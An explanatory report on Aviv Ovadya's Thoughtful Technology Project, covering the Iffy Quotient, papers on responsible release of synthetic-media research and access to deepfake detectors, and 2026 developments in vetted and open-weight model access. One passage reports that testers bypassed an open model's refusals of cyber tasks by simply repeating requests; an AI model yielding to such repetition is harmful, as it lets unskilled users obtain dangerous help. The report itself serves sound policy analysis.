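# The Thoughtful Technology Project: Aviv Ovadya's nonprofit, its research, and how it became the AI &amp; Democracy Foundation

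## What the Thoughtful Technology Project was and why Ovadya founded it

The Thoughtful Technology Project was a small California nonprofit concerned with how new technology changes what people see and believe. Its founder, the technologist Aviv Ovadya, used it for research on deepfakes and on when scientists should withhold results that criminals or propagandists could exploit. According to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *About* page, the same legal entity, Thoughtful Tech Project Inc, now operates under the foundation's name, with Ovadya as chief executive, and focuses on how to make decisions about AI democratically.

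The information ecosystem is the people, media, platforms and tools through which a society makes, spreads and judges information. Synthetic media is audio, video, images or text that software has generated or altered, usually with machine learning (programs that learn patterns from many examples). Deepfakes, such as videos in which one person's face replaces another's, are one kind. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) also count older computer-graphics techniques as synthetic media, because they raise much the same questions for researchers.

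Misinformation is harder to define, because people disagree about what is false and a story can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Iffy Quotient*, Resnick, Ovadya and Gilchrist (2018) defined an item as misinformation if most of the people who receive it would find it false or misleading after weighing all the evidence. This definition leaves the judgment to the audience, but nobody can observe that hypothetical judgment directly, which became a practical problem as soon as they tried to count misinformation.

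### The warnings of 2016 and 2018

Ovadya studied computer science at MIT and wrote software for companies including Quora and Google, according to *Aviv Ovadya*, a biography from the Tow Center, the journalism research centre at Columbia University that later gave him a fellowship. He left that career in the first half of 2016, according to *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis*, a BuzzFeed News profile (Warzel, 2018). He had come to think that Facebook, Twitter and Google had the wrong incentives, putting clicks, shares and advertising ahead of the quality of information. Misleading and divisive stories did well as a result, and he could see nothing to stop somebody from exploiting this on purpose.

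A few weeks before the US election that November, Ovadya made this case to San Francisco Bay Area technologists in a talk titled "Infocalypse". Warzel reports that employees of the big platforms mostly ignored it, including a few from Facebook who later drove the company's work on News Feed integrity. In his essay *What's Worse Than Fake News?* (Ovadya, 2018), he recalls using an off-the-shelf analytics tool in 2016 and finding that a significant share of the most popular news on online platforms was inaccurate or misleading, though he does not give the figure.

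By the time Warzel interviewed him in January 2018, Ovadya had moved on to a second danger, the one that made him well known. He warned that cheap tools for faking sound and video would soon let anyone make it appear that anything had happened. He named several ways this could go wrong. In "diplomacy manipulation", a forged recording of a leader declaring war is just good enough to provoke a hasty response. In "polity simulation", bots posing as constituents flood legislators' phone lines and inboxes until nobody can pick out the real constituents. In "automated laser phishing", software reads a person's social media and then writes to them while imitating a friend. Ovadya thought the likely result was "reality apathy", in which people who meet convincing fakes everywhere give up on telling true from false and stop following the news.

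Ovadya's argument rests mainly on ease of use. A skilled human mimic could already fool one chosen victim, but he worried about the point at which anyone could fool everyone by pressing a button.

Ovadya's first warning came before the election and identified the right problem. The second is much harder to judge because he gave no probabilities for his scenarios and was looking about two decades ahead. Warzel conceded that nobody could reliably model how unfinished technology would affect society. Parts of the second warning still came true quickly. By July 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone could cite a news report of criminals using synthetic voices to steal money. But a handful of frauds cannot confirm reality apathy, which is a claim about how whole populations behave.

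The essay, from spring 2018, matters more for what came next, since it contains a programme. (Ovadya spells the word "infopocalypse" there and defines it as "a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas".) He asks for four things:

- Continuous monitoring of the information ecosystem, so that people can tell whether it is getting better or worse.
- Responsible research and design, with boards that review the likely social impact of AI research and platform changes, much as institutional review boards check the ethics of medical studies.
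- Technical infrastructure to establish that a camera really captured a given video at a given time and place. Forgery detection might do at first, he thought, but not for long.
- A change in what the market for information rewards, for instance in how Facebook turns popularity into prominence.

### Measuring misinformation at Michigan

Ovadya was already doing monitoring work as the founding chief technologist of the Center for Social Media Responsibility at the University of Michigan, a post he held in 2017–18 alongside his fellowship at the Tow Center. The university provost's office helped fund the centre (University of Michigan School of Information, *U-M tool measure 'iffy' news on social media in time for 2018*, 2018). The main thing he built there was the Iffy Quotient, a running measure of how much material from unreliable sites Facebook and Twitter were amplifying.

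Resnick and colleagues wanted a number that came from outside the companies. Critics were judging platforms by embarrassing anecdotes, and if Facebook reported an improvement on a measure it had defined and calculated itself, few people would believe it. The first version, published in October 2018, worked like this. NewsWhip, a commercial monitoring company, tracked new pages on more than 400,000 websites and counted how often people shared, liked or commented on each one. For every day, the Michigan team took the 5,000 most popular links on each platform. They looked up each link's site on the lists of Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating service, and labelled the site "Iffy" if the service had filed it under questionable sources or under conspiracy and pseudoscience. Fox News and Vox passed; Breitbart and Occupy Democrats did not. The quotient was then a simple fraction, which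 the team averaged over seven days:

Iffy Quotient = links from Iffy sites ÷ all 5,000 links

The measure uses a rating service's judgement in place of the audience's considered judgement, and it rates each article by its site, although an unreliable site publishes plenty of accurate articles. Resnick and colleagues acknowledged both substitutions and warned readers not to rely on the absolute level. They defended comparisons between platforms and over time, arguing that the errors should stay roughly constant.

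That assumption is the weak point, because on most days 40 to 60 per cent of the links came from sites that the service had not rated. If its raters fell behind as new sites appeared, the backlog could produce a false trend. When the team switched to ratings from the company NewsGuard in 2019, they found that it covered sites popular in 2019 better than those popular in 2016, and sites popular on Facebook better than those popular on Twitter. They responded by dropping unrated sites from the calculation, which can change the level considerably. If 400 of the 5,000 links are Iffy and 2,500 are unrated, the original formula gives 8 per cent, and the revised one, which divides by the 2,500 rated links, gives 16. Resnick and colleagues report that the trends stayed largely the same, which is some reassurance. In 2023 they changed the measure again, to the share of total engagement that went to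 Iffy sites.

On the original measure, the quotient roughly doubled on both platforms between January and November 2016. Facebook's was higher than Twitter's that year and into 2017, then fell steadily from mid-2017 back to its early-2016 level. Iffy sites' engagement-weighted share of attention was about twice as high on Facebook as on Twitter in 2016, but by October 2018 it was 50 per cent higher on Twitter. Facebook's figure continued to fall, from 12.2 per cent on 1 October 2018 to 7.2 per cent on 1 July 2019, while Twitter's barely moved, from 11.1 to 10.9 per cent, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *U-M's Iffy Quotient shows steady drop of questionable information on social media* (2019).

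The 2016 surge that Ovadya had warned about appears in the data, though he designed the instrument that produced them. The Facebook figures were already improving when he gave his 2018 interviews, which counts slightly against the gloom he expressed in them. The quotient does not show what caused these changes.

### The mission

By October 2018 Ovadya had reduced his role at the Michigan centre to consultant. His biographies give no reason for starting his own organisation. The closest thing to a reason is a complaint in the 2018 essay that no established body of experts had both the motive and the resources to work out how new AI systems and platforms might affect the world.

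The Thoughtful Technology Project wrote on its website that it aimed "to ensure that emerging technology does not irreversibly harm our information ecosystem". Owen Ambur transcribed the statement in September 2021 for a collection of organisations' strategic plans. Technology harms the information ecosystem all the time, and a small nonprofit could hardly promise to prevent that. Preventing irreversible harm is a narrower goal, and it explains an interest in acting early, before a tool has spread. On the same page, the Project wrote that the information ecosystem determines whom people trust, hate and vote for, and even which wars they fight.

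The Project's stated means were "insight, practices, and infrastructure," which roughly match the first three demands of the 2018 essay (monitoring, responsible research, and authentication). The statement has no obvious counterpart to the fourth demand, changing what platforms reward, although Ovadya returned to it later.

For the problems the Project meant to work on, the best guide is its founder's biography, because the mission statement does not list any. MIT Technology Review's *Aviv Ovadya*, a speaker's profile from 2020 that introduces him as the Project's founder, has ten:

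- misinformation
- synthetic media
- content moderation
- recommendation engines, the software that chooses what each user sees next
- distributed sense-making, or how large numbers of people work out together what is going on
- contextualization, meaning the background that a platform or tool supplies alongside a claim
- platform design
- governance
- media literacy
- putting technology ethics into practice

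That is a great deal for an organisation with one known member. The published work covered a fraction of it, mostly synthetic media.

### When it began

The founding date is uncertain by a year or so. *Aviv Ovadya*, an undated author's note in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes the Project as a San Francisco nonprofit "launching soon". The Project existed at least in name by July 2019, when Ovadya listed it as his affiliation on the paper with Whittlestone and gave an email address at its domain. Yet Impala, a database of charities, lists it as established in 2020, with headquarters in Covina, near Los Angeles.

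These dates are consistent if Ovadya began working under the name in 2019 or a little earlier and completed the legal formalities later, as founders of small nonprofits often do. Impala does not specify whether 2020 is the year of incorporation, the tax exemption or something else, and the dates of incorporation and exemption are not established. The Project was active by July 2019 and probably became a formal charity around 2020.

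### Colleagues, clients and money

Ovadya is the only person named in the website text that Ambur transcribed. Impala lists two other members of the corporation's board, Alex Feerst and Robin Lynn Whitmore, but it does so alongside 2024 accounts, so it is unclear whether they were there at the start. The Project announced no formal partner organisations. Ovadya wrote the 2019 paper with Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge, and a 2021 paper about deepfake detectors with Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI and Sean McGregor of both the XPRIZE Foundation and the chip company Syntiant. All three co-authors listed those outside affiliations on the papers.

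Ovadya's ties to other well-known organisations named alongside the Project were part of his own career. He consulted for the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups), the fact-checking site Snopes and Meedan, which makes software for fact-checkers, according to the Belfer Center's *Aviv Ovadya*. His work for Snopes, on a system for deciding which rumours to check first, dates back to his time at the Tow Center. He was also a non-resident fellow of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund, and in 2021–22 a fellow of the Technology and Public Purpose Project at Harvard's Belfer Center. He held both fellowships while still founder of the Project, according to Tech Policy Press' *Aviv Ovadya*, so for at least a year he could publish under any of three affiliations.

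The Project has no recorded funder before 2024. During the Tow Center period, a grant from the Knight prototype programme went to a credibility indicators working group that Ovadya had helped start.

Because Ovadya held so many overlapping posts, this report counts a work as the Project's if it carries the Project's name, either as an author's affiliation or as publisher. The 2019 and 2021 papers qualify. The Iffy Quotient doesn't, because it belongs to Michigan, and neither does the 2018 essay, which Ovadya signed with his Michigan and Columbia titles. The rule is a little crude. The Partnership on AI holds the copyright in the 2021 paper, one of its authors worked there, and Ovadya was a consultant there, so his affiliation on the title page shows which name he was working under but not who paid for the work.

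## The 2019 paper on releasing research that could be misused

The Project's first known paper addressed responsible research, one of the demands in Ovadya's 2018 essay. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone asked how scientists who build tools for faking voices, faces and text should publish their work when fraudsters and propagandists can use it too. The paper is about release practices, the rules and habits that determine which parts of a result researchers share, when, and with whom. Researchers in the field were already arguing about these practices in July 2019. The paper is conceptual, with no experiment or data, and Ovadya and Whittlestone decline to argue for any one release policy, offering a vocabulary and a set of options instead.

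### GPT-2 and Grover

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest in steps over the next nine months. Some AI researchers called this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

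A University of Washington team made a different choice that June with Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news articles. The team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied for it. Rowan Zellers, a PhD student on the team, defended the decision in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He argued that the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build a bigger one. Using the model for propaganda also still took a lot of human labour, because people had to steer it to keep it on message. Above all, he argued, defenders needed the model because Grover was the best detector of its own articles. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grover* that it detected them with 92 per cent accuracy.

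Zellers was unhappy that his team checked every applicant by hand under rules it had made up alone, since the next laboratory might make up different ones. OpenAI was meanwhile negotiating separate legal agreements with four universities and institutes that wanted to study GPT-2. Both teams had improvised something between open and closed research, despite the public argument about the two.

### From a result to a harm

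Ovadya and Whittlestone start with what a publication actually hands over. Loosely following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they distinguish three hazards:

- **Product hazard:** software that somebody can use for harm as it stands. It mainly helps people with little skill, or with too weak a motive to put in much effort.
- **Data hazard:** detailed information or outputs, such as source code, training data or a trained model. It helps people who have some technical ability but no first-rate researchers.
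- **Attention hazard:** publicity for a harmful idea. It helps people who had not realised that a new technology could serve their ends.

Reducing one risk can increase another. If researchers keep quiet about voice-cloning fraud, fewer criminals will think of it, but telephone companies may see no reason to make caller numbers harder to fake until the public is worried.

The DeepNude affair, a few weeks before the paper, is an example of this conflict. The technology site Motherboard reported on an app that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic nudes. The story sent so many visitors to the app's homepage that it went down for a time, and a day later the programmer withdrew the app. Dan Bateyko and Muira McCammon recount the affair in CJR's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019), where they cite the paper and suggest that journalists,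 too, could learn from it about when to publish.

Ovadya and Whittlestone use voice cloning to illustrate three stages by which a hazard becomes a harm. In the first stage, awareness, criminals have to learn that the technology exists and believe that it will help them. A scammer may also have to persuade a boss that it is worth the money. Groups that already use edited audio clips will notice the technology sooner than others.

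The next stage is deployment, which depends on how much expertise the tool requires, how easily someone can reproduce it from the published material, and whether its safeguards can be removed. It also depends on circumstances. A gang that already runs telephone scams can add a cloned voice to them, and in the United States in 2019 it could easily make a call appear to come from a relative's number. The last stage is sustained use. Criminals drop a technique that pays badly or gets them caught, and they may also drop a profitable one if they can't tell it is working.

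The paper's main idea, the access ratchet, follows from this progression. Access to a technology tends to widen and generally can't be undone, so a capability that has become easy to use and profitable to misuse is much harder to deal with than one still in the laboratory. Researchers sometimes reply that nobody has abused their method yet, but Ovadya and Whittlestone answer that such a method could be at any point in the progression. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions on video in real time, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product, which made harm much less likely. Realistic synthetic faces had existed for over a year before websites let anyone generate one instantly.

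They also describe a disinformation ratchet, in which people use disinformation to gain power and then use that power to spread more of it. A party might use synthetic media to win an election, then use its office to control the news and block countermeasures. The two ratchets are connected because slowing the spread of a tool could give a society time to build defences before this cycle takes hold. The sequence is plausible, but they don't work through a historical example, and they develop it much less than their account of voice cloning.

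### Obstacles and borrowed practices

Ovadya and Whittlestone give four reasons why limiting release is hard even for people who favour it. In the *composition problem*, two harmless pieces of research combine into something dangerous. The *slow drip problem* is that research advances in small steps, so there is no obvious point at which to stop publishing. The *conflation problem* is that the capability a field legitimately aims for may also be the one that causes harm. For example, a program that holds a convincing conversation can support people or manipulate them at scale. In the *defector problem*, some laboratories agree to hold back while others carry on and gain an advantage. Ovadya and Whittlestone solve none of these problems, but they argue that release practices could still reduce harm by slowing deployment.

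Other fields have had longer to work on this. Biologists sort microorganisms into risk levels, with stricter handling at each higher level, and laboratories have safety officers and outside audits. In information security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally gives the people responsible a chance to fix it before announcing it, often through a coordinating body. Institutional review boards exempt the least risky proposals, speed up slightly riskier ones and fully review the rest. They can also halt a study they have already approved.

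Ovadya and Whittlestone caution that they did not check how well any of this works. They also leave the limits of the analogies mostly unexplored. A laboratory can lock up a virus sample, but anyone who has a leaked model can make perfect copies for free. Disclosing a security flaw works because somebody can repair the software, but no patch can stop a grandmother from trusting a fake of her grandson's voice.

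They use these fields to derive six things machine learning might need: options for release, guidelines for choosing among them, a process for applying the guidelines, training, someone to decide who gets access, and organisations to run it all. They develop only the release options in detail.

### The menu of options

The menu has three dimensions: content, timing and distribution. Content ranges from a fully working system to a written description or a list of harmful uses, with a modifiable system, source code, training data and trained models in between. A team can release its work immediately, on a set date, after periodic reviews, after an outside event, or in stages of increasing power. It can distribute the work publicly, by individual request, through informal communities of trusted researchers, or by safety level, where a person or organisation that passes an audit gets everything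 at that level. The team picks one option from each dimension and can choose differently for each part of its work.

Suppose a university team builds a system that clones a voice from ten seconds of speech, intended for patients who are losing their own. It might decide as follows:

| Part of the work | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the method | At once | Everyone |
| Web demonstration limited to five consenting actors' voices | At once | Everyone |
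| Trained model | At once, with a review every two months | Clinics and detection researchers who apply |
| Training code | When another team publishes an equivalent | Everyone |
| List of likely scams | Three months before the description | Fraud teams at banks and telephone companies |

Patients get help early and other scientists can discuss the method, while a casual fraudster gets only five voices that are no use to him. But a small clinic abroad may fail the check or never hear of the plan, outsiders can't fully replicate the work, and one careless recipient could leak the model. Still, the team has made five separate decisions instead of a single yes-or-no choice.

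The paper lists safeguards that makers of commercial tools can add to their products: consent from the person imitated, watermarks, output that stays detectable, and a central record of every modification. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, made users speak particular phrases, so a recording of somebody else would not be enough to clone that person's voice.

Ovadya took this advice to a wider audience in *Making deepfake tools doesn’t have to be irresponsible. Here’s how*, an MIT Technology Review article that links to the paper. Unlike the paper, the article takes sides, calling for toolmakers to vet customers or limit what those customers could fake, investors to refuse money to companies that made no attempt to reduce misuse, and app stores to require safeguards by default. Ovadya conceded that many of these efforts might "buy us only a little more time".

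Some companies now work this way, though there is no sign that they took the idea from Ovadya. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) report in *From Principles to Practices* that the video company Synthesia moderates content as customers create it, before it reaches any social network. Open-source tools are a harder case. Ovadya thought safeguards would have some value there, since many bad actors lack the skill to remove them. But Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) warn in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* that ethics measures designed for companies may suit open-source communities badly, because the two work so differently.

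### The case for openness

Ovadya and Whittlestone trace the dispute to four disagreements. People differ in how much they value openness for its own sake and in how they weigh the risk of misuse against the dangers of secrecy. They also disagree about how well restrictions work, since a restriction achieves little if somebody else will soon build the same thing. Finally, they disagree about future needs, because someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has reason to practise restraint now, even if today's models are harmless.

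There are strong arguments for openness. Open publication lets scientists check and extend each other's work, and it spreads the benefits beyond the institutions that paid for it. Secrecy can frighten the public by making a modest advance look like a weapon. It can also fail. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the largest version of GPT-2, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. Defenders also lose time if they can't study the tools they face.

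A more fundamental objection is that restricting a technology concentrates power, because those who restrict it keep it for themselves. A few rich laboratories and countries would decide how AI develops and who may examine it, and they could cite safety while protecting a commercial lead. Training costs already shut out most universities, and vetting would also make researchers seek approval from a gatekeeper who may be a competitor.

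Ovadya and Whittlestone accept that this danger is real, but reply that common standards, perhaps run by outside bodies, could limit misuse without leaving the decision to the laboratories. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) develop this reply in a companion paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, also under the Project's name. They argue that legitimate institutions would stop laboratories from using misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They add that the existing default is less open than its defenders suppose, since few laboratories always publish a system that others can run. Companies were already deciding on their own to withhold results, so better procedures might even make some research more open.

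This is a good answer to the worry that companies would keep research secret on a whim, but a weaker answer to the objection to restriction in general. It relies on institutions that did not exist and whose own power someone would have to check, so the objection stands until they exist.

### The recommendations and what came of them

The paper ends with three recommendations. Researchers should work with subject experts to map the risks and possible remedies, using a shared vocabulary. The field should build a community around these questions, with regular workshops and routine evaluation of a project's likely impact. Funders should pay for institutions that provide expert reviewers, vet people who request sensitive work, and set release procedures so that each team doesn't have to invent its own.

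The second idea, impact evaluation, was adopted soonest. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a broader impact statement in 2020 and introduced a checklist covering societal impact in 2021. It also hosted a workshop on the subject, according to Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The 2019 paper can't be credited for this, because Ovadya and Whittlestone took the idea from a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already suggested assessing risk before publication. The Partnership on AI cites the companion paper on the difficulty of balancing open inquiry against harm, but Ovadya also worked for the Partnership as a consultant.

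The clearest trace of the 2019 paper is in OpenAI's report on GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues cite the paper when discussing how to improve model sharing, and suggest vetting participants once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, which closely resembles the paper's safety levels. They also found little sign that GPT-2 was being misused, but this doesn't settle whether delaying the model's release was worthwhile. They were watching public forums, where capable state agencies would not advertise their activities, and nobody can compare the outcome with an immediate release.

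Progress on independent institutions was slow. In 2021 the Partnership still listed advisory bodies and risk categories for AI research as work to be done. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

AI companies have since adopted vetted access, and they decide who gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and shared it only with selected partners such as Apple, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026). Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, on 9 June. It had the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but passed risky requests to a weaker one, according to Axios' *Anthropic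 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

By November, security teams could apply to a verification programme covering several current models and future ones, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programme is very similar to the scheme Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted somebody to prototype, but it lacks the independent body that was supposed to make the scheme legitimate. The similarity isn't evidence that their proposal influenced the programme.

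### Whether the ratchet held

For synthetic media, it largely did. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In 2024, Leibowicz and Cardona cited a financial firm that had lost $25 million to a deepfake scam.

Hosted models are different because their owner can switch them off. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. To comply, the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It restored Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. The 2019 paper, written mostly about publishing code and models, hardly considers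 that access to a very widely used system could be withdrawn overnight. The episode also supports the worry about power, since Anthropic complained that the government gave no specific details of its security concern in its letter.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fit the ratchet almost exactly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute calls the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible". Its testers found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. They had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. That counts against Ovadya's hope that safeguards in open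 tools would stop unskilled users.

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap had widened again. For a model first shown to partners in April, Epoch's estimate would give defenders until roughly October or November before an open equivalent appeared. That timing is uncertain, since the institute warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat Mythos's big jump.

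In a June 2026 article, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that such abilities could no longer be kept to benign users. Calling the debate moot goes too far if the aim is delay. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models, and half a year is long enough to fix a good deal of software.

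But a head start helps only if the fixes reach users in time. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet shipped to users.

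## Who should have access to deepfake detectors

In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) asked who should have access to tools for detecting synthetic media. The 2019 paper was mostly about access to tools for making it. The 2021 paper counts as the Project's work because of Ovadya's affiliation, but the Partnership on AI, which supplied the committee that advised all three authors, contributed at least as much.

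### What a detector does

A detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that software made or altered a video, image or audio recording. The most common detectors are neural networks, which learn from many examples labelled real or synthetic. They pick up artifacts, the traces that the generating software leaves behind, such as teeth that vanish between frames or sound patterns that no human voice produces. People can also expose a fake by finding the original footage, comparing the fake with another camera's recording, or remembering that a candidate it shows was abroad that day. Leibowicz and colleagues focus on artifacts because most detection research did.

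Leibowicz and colleagues write that "the more accessible detection technology becomes, the more easily it can be circumvented." A reporter in Nairobi can't use a detector that one company keeps to itself, but if everyone can examine it, forgers can learn what it misses. Forgers also learn from a detector's use, because a platform that labels a fake as soon as it appears shows them that this one failed. The researchers conclude that every use makes a detector less likely to work in future, particularly against the most capable opponents.

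Keeping a detector secret does not guarantee that it is accurate either. In a 2020 competition funded by Facebook, one entry ranked first on videos Facebook had made for it, with about 83 per cent accuracy. On videos from real users, the same entry scored about 57 per cent and ranked 905th. The best entry on the user videos scored about 65 per cent, when random guessing would give 50, even though nobody had designed those videos to beat a detector.

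The problem is worse when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million videos a day, 100 of them synthetic. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine videos would flag 90 fakes and nearly 50,000 genuine videos.

### Ten advisers and five levels of access

Leibowicz and colleagues consulted ten people in three hour-long workshops, then gave them three weeks to comment on the ideas. Three worked in research and development at global media organisations. Another three worked at large technology companies, one in product management and two in policy. Two were machine-learning researchers, and two were experts in human rights and the worldwide threat from misinformation. Because the group was small and weighted towards large institutions, the paper's conclusions are best read as informed judgement.

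The paper uses six fictional characters to give people from such different fields common examples to discuss. "Bully Bob" is a teenager who fakes embarrassing clips of schoolmates with consumer apps. "Nation-state Nancy" runs a secret military team with first-rate researchers. Restricting access to a detector hinders Bob a lot but Nancy much less, because she may be able to steal or rebuild it.

The paper distinguishes five levels at which a developer can expose a detector:

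| Level | What outsiders get | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | The working detector, to run themselves | Widest use, least protection |
| Open access queries | Results for almost anything they submit | Easy to use, but determined forgers will eventually defeat it |
| Public untrained model | The design, which they must train on their own data | Useful mainly to people with researchers' skills and resources |
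| Controlled access service | Results for approved users, often with a limit on the number of checks | Good protection, and the owner can withdraw access |
| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even the knowledge that it exists | Most protection, no direct help to outsiders |

### Who should get which tool

Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that no level of access to detectors is best for every purpose. They recommend "goldilocks exposure" because too much secrecy is also harmful. It means fewer people research detection and most defenders never get the latest advances.

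They would give the strongest detectors to a few trusted organisations, mainly for checking material that could affect millions of lives. Weaker versions would go to civil society hubs, such as First Draft, a nonprofit that fought misinformation. The hubs would vet journalists and others in their networks, and a detector's owner would monitor its use and limit the number of checks. A hub would have a reason to share access widely, but would lose its own access if it vetted carelessly. If a suspicious item looked harmful enough, the hub could pass it to people with better detectors.

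This resembles the vetted access in the 2019 paper, but adds money and training. Leibowicz and colleagues want outside funders to support forensic services for newsrooms that can't afford their own. They doubt that governments could impose such a scheme by law, because earlier attempts to restrict strong encryption software failed.

### A video on the eve of a vote

During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that the election was off and that she was withdrawing. She went on to win (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). Suppose a small regional newspaper receives a similar clip at 9 p.m., ten hours before the polls open.

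Under the paper's scheme, a reporter submits the clip to the hub's basic detector, which rates it as probably genuine. If the detector is right 80 per cent of the time on both real and fake videos, and the editor had thought a fake as likely as not, there is still a one-in-five chance that the clip is fake. That is far too high for a story that could keep voters at home, so the hub passes the clip to a forensic team with stronger tools. Meanwhile, the reporter calls the campaign, looks for the earliest copy online and asks whether anyone else was filming. If the candidate confirms by phone that she is still running, the reporter's newsroom can report that without waiting for the forensic team.

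With a fully open detector, the newspaper could have had its first result in a minute without asking anyone. But the forger could have used the same detector beforehand, and then the 80 per cent figure would no longer hold. With a private detector, the newspaper could only have phoned for help. The tiered scheme avoids both problems, as long as someone at the hub is available to respond.

Britain's Electoral Commission is developing a system that, according to Ball, is meant to notify candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting. That is a long time if a deepfake appears the night before a vote. Leibowicz and colleagues thought trusted parties could share a detector's results in this way without greatly weakening it.

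### The people left out

The main objection to restricted access is that it excludes the people who most need help. A large broadcaster will pass any vetting process, but a community activist documenting abuses may not know one exists. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, and the Partnership on AI used the detection dilemma as the starting point for focus groups with journalists, fact-checkers and activists from Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa (WITNESS, 2021). Many participants leaned towards controlled access through an intermediary, but they warned that the intermediary could be a dominant media house that is close to the government or not trusted. They concluded that access had to be "controlled AND open", with free tools for the most vulnerable.

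A case from Myanmar shows why free tools alone would not be enough. In March 2021 a video appeared in which a detained politician claimed to have given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi. His face and voice were oddly distorted, and many people suspected a deepfake. Amateur investigators ran the clip through an online detector, which rated it fake with over 90 per cent certainty. According to WITNESS, the video was probably not a deepfake, but the investigators had no training in interpreting the score and no expert to ask.

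Ovadya had already described this danger in an article on deepfake myths for the Alliance for Securing Democracy. He argued that people's growing unwillingness to believe real media might be even more worrying than their belief in fakes, since a politician could disown a damaging but genuine video. Detectors offer limited help here because, as Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledge, the tools of the time could not confirm that a video was authentic.

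They only partly answer the objection about access. They concede that without enough investment in hubs and forensic services, restrictions could protect detectors in rich countries and leave poorer countries with very little, though they note that some people might prefer even that to detectors that are useless everywhere. They call for equity but leave to future research how to achieve it, who should get access, what kind of access they should get, and who should decide.

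Ovadya returned to the subject that September in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021). The paper separated access (who may use a tool, and on what terms) from utility (how well it works) and equity (whether people have the capacity to use it as well as permission). Ovadya also proposed an International Media Authenticity Council, which WITNESS cited as one possible model for escalating the hardest cases.

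Part of that system has existed since March 2023, when WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects frontline journalists and human rights groups with forensic experts. WITNESS reports that in 36 per cent of the cases analysed, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result, for reasons such as heavy compression or unrepresentative training data. The figure can't be applied to online media in general, because these were cases that someone had found hard enough to refer.

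The experts matter as much as the tools. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video used as evidence against protesters in Georgia. Analysis flagged it as AI because someone had blurred parts and drawn a red circle on it, and the experts had to explain that this was ordinary editing. The tools lacked training data for recordings in Khmer or Libyan Arabic, and the experts were less help with these because they sometimes didn't know the language either.

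Companies still decide who gets their deepfake detectors. In November 2026 TikTok introduced a detection tool for public figures, according to Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026). Public figures are obvious targets, but they can also get a platform's attention more easily than most people.

### How detectors perform on media in circulation

Two studies have tested detectors on material that people encountered in real life. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and a free checking service had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. They labelled items real or fake by tracing sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and discarded any they couldn't classify.

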